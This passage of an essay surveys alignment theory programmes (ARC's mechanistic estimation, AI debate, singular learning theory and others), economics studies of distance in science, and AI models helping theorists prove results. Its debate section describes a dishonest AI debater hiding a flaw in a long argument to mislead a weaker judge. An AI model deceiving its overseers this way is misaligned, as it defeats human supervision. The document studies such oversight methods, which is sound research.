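An example from the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* shows how this differs from sampling. The problem is to estimate whether more numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Someone might check 1,000 numbers at random. If numbers with an even count lead by 20, sampling suggests a lead of 2% over the whole range. A heuristic argument instead starts by assuming that the two kinds are equally common and that the result for one number gives no information about any other. The 1,000 results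 then change the estimate only for those 1,000 numbers, so the estimated lead is 20 in a billion, which is much closer to the truth. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if, like this one, it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the cases already seen.

The same idea works on a single artificial neuron. Suppose the neuron outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and that its inputs follow a standard bell curve. Calculus gives an average output of 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve. ARC's algorithm uses the average, spread and finer details of the shape at each layer to calculate those at the next, until it reaches the output.

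In the Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman called that year's progress the fastest since 2022 and credited most of it to a narrower goal, beating random sampling. In May 2026 the team reached that goal for one kind of network. The team's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of a simple, wide network without running it. The estimates are more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice.

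But the networks in that result have random weights, and training is what makes a network useful or dangerous. A trained network can contain a mechanism that makes many neurons act together, and an estimate that assumes they are unrelated is then badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects any such error to have a structural cause, which could be described to the algorithm to correct the estimate. It hopes to find these structures by watching them form during training, since in the worst case a finished network could hide them completely. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks with two layers. Even so, an ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody there fully understood a single non-trivial example of feeding structure into an estimate. The team had also spent very little time on realistic inputs, or on what the AI should be aligned to.

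Outsiders have begun to use the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of networks on which to study one of ARC's conjectures. Outsiders are also writing code for ARC's estimation problem, which ARC has turned into a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). There is no sign that any company uses the estimates, and the method isn't ready for the models companies sell.

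### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise an AI whose work is too hard for a person to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner.

Suppose one AI gives a total for a list of a million numbers, and another says the total is wrong. The judge can't add up the list but can look up any one entry. The challenger asks for the totals of the two halves. If the claimed total was wrong, either the halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one half's total is wrong too. The challenger points to that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up. A good challenger therefore wins exactly when the original total was false.

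Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a much more general result. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that just checks a written argument from one adviser can decide only questions in NP, which PSPACE contains. They also ran a small experiment in which a program identified a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

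Real debaters aren't perfect, so a dishonest one can build a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate, a version in which an honest debater can win with about as much effort as its opponent. Their proof assumes that tiny changes in the probabilities of the intermediate claims don't affect the answer.

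Experiments on debate between language models are encouraging, within limits. In 2024 a team led from University College London had two models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. A Google DeepMind team tested a wider range of tasks that year and found that debate worked better than listening to one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge already had all the information, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

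Arb Research lists Google among the funders of debate. None of the six pieces of work it lists for the year to November 2025 describes a company training a deployed model with debate, though a company could do so without publishing it. Debate has therefore reached the third grade of uptake, partly because Irving brought it from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the AI Security Institute, and partly because anybody with two language models can try it.

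### Near and far compared

The table gives the highest grade of uptake by people other than a theory's own authors, so far as the public record shows it.

| Theory | Place | Problem | First date | Highest uptake | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Berkeley | Beliefs about unproved mathematics | 2016 | Extended | Co-authors |
| Heuristic arguments | Berkeley | Predicting rare failures from a network's weights | 2022 | Implemented, in a paid contest | Prize money |
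| Debate | San Francisco, London | Supervising work too hard to check | 2018 | Implemented | People moved, experiments |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Haifa | Learning when every hypothesis is incomplete | 2018 | Implemented, on toy problems | Funders, remote research programme |
| Updateless decision theory and program equilibrium | Scattered | Choosing when others can predict the choice | 2009 | Implemented, in small tournaments | Forum, workshops in Berkeley |
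| Ideal agents | Lugano, Canberra | What perfect learners would do | 2000 | Extended | People moved to companies |
| Singular learning theory | Tokyo, Melbourne | How training selects a solution | 2009, for alignment 2023 | Implemented, on large models | Experiments, co-authors |
| Gradual disempowerment | Prague and elsewhere | Losing influence without a takeover | 2025 | Extended, and measured in user data | Co-authors |
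| Agents that aim for a range | Potsdam | Avoiding extreme optimisation | 2024 | Cited | Papers |
| Indifference to a stop button | Eindhoven | Safe shutdown | 2019 | Cited | Papers |
| Critiques of the case for AI risk | Several universities | Whether most goals lead to power-seeking | 2019 | Extended | Journals, fellowships |

No theory in the table has reached the fourth grade. Two of the distant theories got the bottom grade, and none of the three from the hubs did. That difference may only be because the hub theories came from well-known organisations, since an obscure project in Berkeley is unlikely to be picked for a comparison like this.

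Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are the closest match. Both replace ordinary Bayesian beliefs with something that a limited reasoner could have, both are very abstract, and MIRI paid for work on both. Academics outside the field probably know logical induction better. But neither has come close to being used in a deployed model, which suggests that a theory's subject affects its practical use more than where it was developed.

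ARC's work can also be compared with singular learning theory, since both try to learn something from a network's weights that ordinary tests would miss. Singular learning theory, the one developed far from the hubs, has gone further. Murfet's collaborators used it to retrain a large reward model, while ARC experimented on transformers with one to four layers and then moved to simpler networks. ARC wants a much stronger guarantee, so its progress would be slower anywhere, but being near the AI companies didn't get its theory into large models first.

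Staffing doesn't favour the hubs either. Arb Research's 2025 review puts developmental interpretability, which grew out of singular learning theory, at 10 to 50 full-time staff. It gives 5 to 10 for work at the AI Security Institute on proofs that a safety method would succeed with enough resources, 1 to 10 for heuristic arguments, and 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda. It has no figure for debate. Arb lists four funders for Kosoy's small group and one for the institute's programme, the institute itself.

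Resolution's founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected deep learning at the largest scale. They were arguing for a bigger organisation, so they had a reason to stress the failures of small ones. But the claim also applies to Timaeus, where several of them had worked, as well as to the groups in Berkeley.

One alignment method, training on human preferences, did go from a paper to deployed models. Christiano and Irving both worked on it early. The method is experimental, and its inventors worked inside the companies. This is some evidence that being inside a company helps a usable method spread, but not that theorems benefit much from being developed near one.

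### Does nearness narrow the choice of problems?

Resolution's founders stayed out of the AI companies partly because they think safety research there has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical.

Arb Research's figures support the second half of the complaint better than the first. The three theory programmes with staff estimates, from Berkeley, London and Haifa, have at most 23 people in total, while more than 500 people work on adjusting models after their initial training. But the review also lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, which cover a wide range of subjects, including interpretability, control, and the character and welfare of its models. None appears to be a theory team, judging by their names.

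It is also unclear who does the narrowing. Arb quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers "are going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is right, researchers choose similar experiments without being told to, perhaps because the results come quickly and colleagues care about them. An employer's products and deadlines could cause this in any city. MIRI and ARC spent years in Berkeley on problems that hardly anyone at the companies was studying, so theorists can live near the companies without sharing their interests.

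Theorists can also narrow their own field by sharing assumptions. A reader of MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them thought about it in similar ways. The reader compared them to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. On this view, MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable, and the remedy is more people who start from different assumptions.

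Singular learning theory and the Potsdam work on target ranges fit that description, since they came from algebraic geometry and climate science. But the useful difference was what these people already knew, and Murfet could have brought the same geometry to an office in Berkeley. The stronger case for distance is that a field gathered around a few institutions depends on what their leaders believe. For example, a whole team lost its employer because two people at MIRI no longer had hope in agent foundations.

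## What does distance cost a theorist, and can AI models make up for it?

Eleven theories are too few to measure the effect of distance, especially since most of the theorists chose where to live. Economists have studied distance in other sciences using data on thousands of researchers. In the best of these studies, something unrelated to research kept scientists apart or brought them together, such as Soviet censorship, the Nazi purge of German universities, or asbestos on a Paris campus.

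### How Soviet mathematics went its own way

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how far Soviet and Western mathematicians drifted apart. Between 1922 and 1992 the Soviet government controlled, with varying strictness, which scientists could write to Western colleagues, travel, publish abroad or read Western work. In 1936 a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of, among other things, saving his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost exclusively in Russian, in Soviet journals.

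American mathematicians published about three times as many papers as Soviet ones. If both groups had shared the same interests, each field would have had about 0.33 Soviet papers for every American one. Between 1984 and 1989, the ratio was 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

Borjas and Doran think the main reason was where certain mathematicians happened to start schools. Andrey Kolmogorov began publishing important work on probability in the 1930s and drew talented students to Moscow State University for four decades, among them the teenage Vladimir Arnold. The Soviet Union was still strong in both men's subjects in the 1980s. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard played the same role in the topology of manifolds, but nobody did in the Soviet Union. Money and politics mattered too. Soviet mathematicians had less funding for fields that needed equipment, such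 as computer science, and an American who knew some of them said statistics was politically dangerous because it involved massaging sensitive data.

The separation left Soviet and American mathematicians each knowing things the other group didn't. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But bringing the two groups together did not clearly increase the total amount of mathematics produced. After 1992, Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published less and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. The new arrivals' papers roughly made up for the loss. Borjas and Doran suggest that jobs, journal space and readers' attention were limited. The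 same limits could apply to a field that gathers its theorists in one city.

Much of this doesn't apply to alignment theory. Nobody censors a theorist in Haifa or Prague, who can read the same forums as people in Berkeley. The Soviet Union also had about 12,000 mathematicians, enough to be one another's students, critics and rivals. The point about a founder's influence applies better, since that influence doesn't require censorship. Hutter's students in Canberra, for example, spent years on the ideal agent he had defined in Lugano.

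American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but translation didn't guarantee readers. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt, but Soviet rockets had found it in 1959 and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961. The study's most relevant finding is that American mathematicians cited older Soviet papers more after the Soviet Union fell, although they could already read them before then. The share of their citations that went to these papers rose by 40% relative to the earlier trend. Some of the increase may have come from émigrés who cited their own early work from American addresses, but the rest suggests that people are more likely to read a paper once they can meet its author.

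### Who hears about a theorem?

In *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows*, Head, Li and Minondo (2019) measured how much such contacts matter in mathematics. They took 29,404 citations made between 1980 and 2009 and compared each citing paper with others from the same year and narrow field that could have cited the same work but didn't. They used career records and a database of doctoral supervisors to identify fourteen kinds of tie between authors, including having co-written a paper, worked in the same department or had the same supervisor.

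The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how each barrier changes the odds of a citation.

| Barrier between the authors | Ignoring ties | With ties held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as far apart | −14% | −8% |
| Different countries | −21% | −9% |
| Different official languages | −8% | −2% |

So roughly half or more of the apparent effect of geography arises because people tend to know others nearby. About 30% of the mathematicians worked at the university where they earned their doctorate, and only 18% had moved more than 5,000 kilometres from it.

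An average tie raised the odds of a citation by 80%, and former students cited their supervisors' papers about four times as often as otherwise expected. Such ties could partly reflect shared interests. When Head and colleagues compared only papers on very similar subjects, an average tie raised the odds by 46%.

Distance itself mattered less over time, and after 2004 it no longer had a statistically significant effect once the study accounted for ties. But one more tie increased the odds by 72% in 1990 and by 94% in 2007, even though search engines and online preprints had made papers far easier to find.

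Ties mattered most for papers with three citations or fewer, papers less than about nine years old, and papers from another field. Head and colleagues conclude that ties spread information. If mathematicians cited their friends out of loyalty, there would be no obvious reason for ties to matter more when a paper was hard to find. Trust could also explain the pattern, because it is easier to rely on an unfamiliar proof when you know its author is careful.

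Data from a large annual conference support the same conclusion. The odds that one mathematician would cite another's paper were 8.3 times as high if both had taken part in the meeting where the author presented it. Taking part in the same meeting made almost no difference if the author presented something else. But citations are rare. The wider data had about 9 for every 100,000 pairs of papers that could have produced one, and 8.3 times that is still only about 75.

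This is the study that applies best to alignment theory, which also consists largely of definitions and theorems. When Kosoy's first bandit paper appeared, it had all three features that make ties important: it was new, had few citations, and used ideas that most learning theorists didn't know. Alignment researchers could learn about it from a few forums that most of them read. A learning theorist with no interest in AI risk was more likely to hear about it from a colleague or at a conference. By this account, living in Haifa matters less than whether Kosoy knows someone who knows the right learning theorists, and her doctoral supervisor is himself a learning theorist.

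### Losing the people next door

Good scientists often work near other good scientists, so it is hard to tell whether nearby colleagues improve their work. Fabian Waldinger studied a case in which many scientists suddenly lost colleagues. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians at German universities, most of them because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. The losses varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost almost 60% of its mathematicians and 40% of its physicists, but none of its chemists.

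Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, a draft, followed everyone who taught these subjects at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared the publications of scientists who had lost colleagues in their department with those of scientists who hadn't. The dismissed physicists and mathematicians had been better than average, and universities took years to fill many of the posts, but the scientists who stayed published about as much as before. More teaching and general disruption should have made losing colleagues look more harmful than it was, so this result is more convincing than a fall in output would have been. Waldinger (2012), in the published *Peer effects in science*, reached the same conclusion, even when the lost colleagues were of very high quality.

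By contrast, Waldinger's draft estimates put the loss of output after losing a co-author at about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Only recent partnerships mattered, and many were between people at different universities who wrote to each other often. Mathematicians co-wrote only 11% of their papers, too few for Waldinger to test the effect.

The departments still suffered from losing the people who did much of their work. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) estimates that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run.

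An established theorist with a good collaborator elsewhere may reasonably conclude from this that they can live anywhere. But the scientists in the study already had posts, and counting their papers shows little about whether they chose good problems. According to the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students, who didn't yet have a network outside their university. Alignment theory depends heavily on people at that stage, so distance probably affects its newcomers more than its founders.

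### Laboratories on the move

Established scientists may need collaborators more than neighbours, but they first have to find them. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied how scientists find collaborators at the Jussieu campus in Paris. France banned asbestos in public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers, and from 1997 workers cleared the campus in stages. Over 17 years, its laboratories moved in five large waves, often at short notice and with little say over where they went.

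Laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times as likely to work together, but neighbours that moved apart were not significantly less likely to do so. Catalini attributes this to proximity mainly helping scientists discover one another, after which they can keep in touch from a distance. Even a short meeting may be enough. In an experiment he cites, scientists who spent 90 minutes in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Similarly, the decision theorists' mailing list grew out of their 2010 workshop in Berkeley.

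However, laboratories that moved apart grew less alike in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, while neighbouring laboratories grew more alike. Neighbours were also 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations. They produced more weak papers too, presumably because it is easier to try out a doubtful idea when the other team is nearby.

The effect of first meeting someone should also apply to theorists. The effect on quality may not apply to them, because part of it could come from coordinating experiments and equipment, which theorists don't need to do. Catalini found that collaboration increased most between laboratories that had been least likely to meet in other ways, such as at conferences, and that their joint papers were more likely to be influential. Murfet and the British government's alignment team are that kind of pair, although they started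 working together before they shared an office.

### Do remote teams have fewer new ideas?

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it had replaced that work. A preprint with the same title, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), reports the following chances that a team's work would be disruptive:

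| Where the team members were | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| In the same place | 28% | 67% |
| Apart, in the same time zone | 24% | 61% |
| In different time zones | 22% | 55% |

For papers, two-thirds of the decline appears as soon as the team is no longer in one place, and crossing time zones adds only two percentage points. Members of remote teams worked together mostly on later, technical tasks, and less often on coming up with ideas or designing the research.

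This is weaker evidence about distance than the earlier studies, because nothing forced these teams to work apart. People may prefer to develop a risky idea with someone nearby and bring in a distant specialist when they need a particular calculation. The result also depends on how success is measured, since papers by more distant teams received more citations on average in their first five years. And the comparison leaves out people who work alone, as Holtman did in Eindhoven. The decision theorists are an exception to the general pattern, since they exchanged new ideas online and met in Berkeley to write a joint paper.

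### What GPT-6 did for two theorists

Colleagues listen to half-formed ideas, know the literature, find mistakes and sometimes suggest the missing step in a proof. AI models can now do at least some of this for anyone with an internet connection. Kosoy and Pathak describe in unusual detail how they used AI models in their October 2026 paper on robust bandits.

The paper came out of a few months of research, including many brainstorming sessions with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. Kosoy and Pathak did most of the work of proving that several versions of the problem are computationally intractable, and that a fast learner can keep its regret to about *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, while GPT helped them find relevant literature. They then gave GPT-6 Astra all their notes and observations, and it improved the bound to about √*T*.

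They also used GPT-6 and two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, to help with the writing. People wrote most of the main text. For the proofs in the appendix, Kosoy and Pathak gave the models notes containing the arguments and detailed style instructions. The models wrote drafts, and the two authors revised the drafts and the instructions over several rounds.

Finding the better bound was a real contribution, the kind one would hope for from an excellent colleague who had read the draft. The problem was also very well prepared, because GPT-6 Astra had a proof to improve and a known target. Kosoy's thesis had already reached √*T* with a learner that might be too slow to run. The model kept the new learner's basic design and changed how it scores its options and decides when to update.

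AI has also proved much harder theorems. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. Complexity theorists had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. It implies that if you use only additions and multiplications, the number of steps needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. This problem, too, already had an exact statement, written decades earlier. The bandit result is less impressive as mathematics but better evidence about distance, because two theorists outside the AI companies used the models on a question of their own.

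This is still only one case, and Kosoy also had a co-author and a group of learning theorists at the Technion, so nobody can tell how much of the models' help replaced something she would otherwise have lacked. Theorists in Berkeley can use the same models, so the models make distance matter less only if they help isolated people more than well-connected ones. That seems likely for checking a proof or finding a reference, where the models are most useful to someone who has no colleague to ask. But people in a hub may learn better ways of using the models from one another, which would make distance matter more.

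Models could also help a distant theorist's work reach its readers. A search engine usually requires the right terms, whereas a model might find the same idea under another name. It could have helped Kosoy's group find out early on that economists had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, or helped an economist find the discussion of it on an alignment forum. But in mathematics, personal ties became more valuable during the years when search improved most, perhaps because finding a paper is easier than deciding whether it is worth a week of reading.

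### Who gets the strongest models?

Kosoy and Pathak used publicly released models. Resolution's founders expect long periods when outsiders have no general access to some of the strongest models. A company might share such a model only with organisations that spend heavily on security, even if it wants independent researchers to use it. Or it might have to restrict access because someone else also has a say in the decision.

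A small group in Prague or Haifa could hardly pay for that kind of security, and paying for it might not be enough. As the European AI Forum describes it, the American directive on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models would exclude many distant theorists whatever precautions they took. Now that models can help prove theorems, losing access would put these theorists at a new disadvantage.

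Research budgets could widen the gap further. Resolution's founders expect most of their impact to come from automated research, which means paying for models to produce enormous amounts of text. They were preparing to raise $1 billion or more if they could show that many automated projects were succeeding at once. One billion dollars is about 2,500 times what Kosoy's group reported spending in one year.

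How much this matters depends on how theory advances. Kosoy and Pathak describe conversations over a few months, which a small group can afford. If most new results came from conversations like these, a distant theorist with a public model would be only slightly behind. But if most results came from running thousands of attempts and keeping the few that worked, the richest groups would have a large advantage.

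That second method works best when answers are easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof, so a company can run many copies of a model on a famous problem and discard the failed attempts. Resolution's founders cite the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an AI system recently disproved. People developed that system interactively, then let it run on its own on a large set of well-defined problems. The founders expect automated alignment research to look more like today's AI-assisted programming at first, with people and models gradually building something large together.

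### Which theorem is worth proving?

Alignment theory has few problems as well defined as VP ≠ VNP. Resolution's founders argue that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that researchers also need judgement about which theorems to prove. People develop this judgement through long experience and close mentoring. The founders believe that models can develop it too, but when Resolution launched in June 2026, they thought models had much less of it than the best human researchers.

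In the bandit paper, GPT-6 Astra improved a bound, but Kosoy had chosen years earlier to study hypotheses that are only partly complete and to compare the learner with what the true hypothesis guarantees. Those choices determine whether the theorem is relevant to alignment. Matolcsi's example of an agent that needlessly loses a point every round, yet almost meets its guarantee, shows how such choices can go wrong. A computer could check a proof that this agent has low regret and find no mistake, because the definition of regret ignores the lost points.

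The founders also warn that when research relies on judgement, some mistakes are very hard to catch. They refer readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a fuller discussion. Even a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce hundreds of correct theorems about a badly chosen definition, and its users could mistake them for progress.

Resolution plans to test ideas by looking for proofs and by running experiments. Its founders say their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt that an experiment could reduce. This favours groups that can both look for proofs and run experiments. Murfet's collaborators could test their ideas on real networks, but Kosoy has no comparable experiment for most of her agenda.

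For now, models are best at the parts of a colleague's job that someone can write down. They are weaker at passing on a sense of which problems matter, which beginners usually learn from a supervisor. Resolution wants to change this by bringing experts together, giving them many chances to exercise their judgement, and collecting data that models could learn it from. Its founders intend to publish openly by default and share their automated tools with similar organisations, but they don't yet know how much the security rules for the strongest models would let them share.
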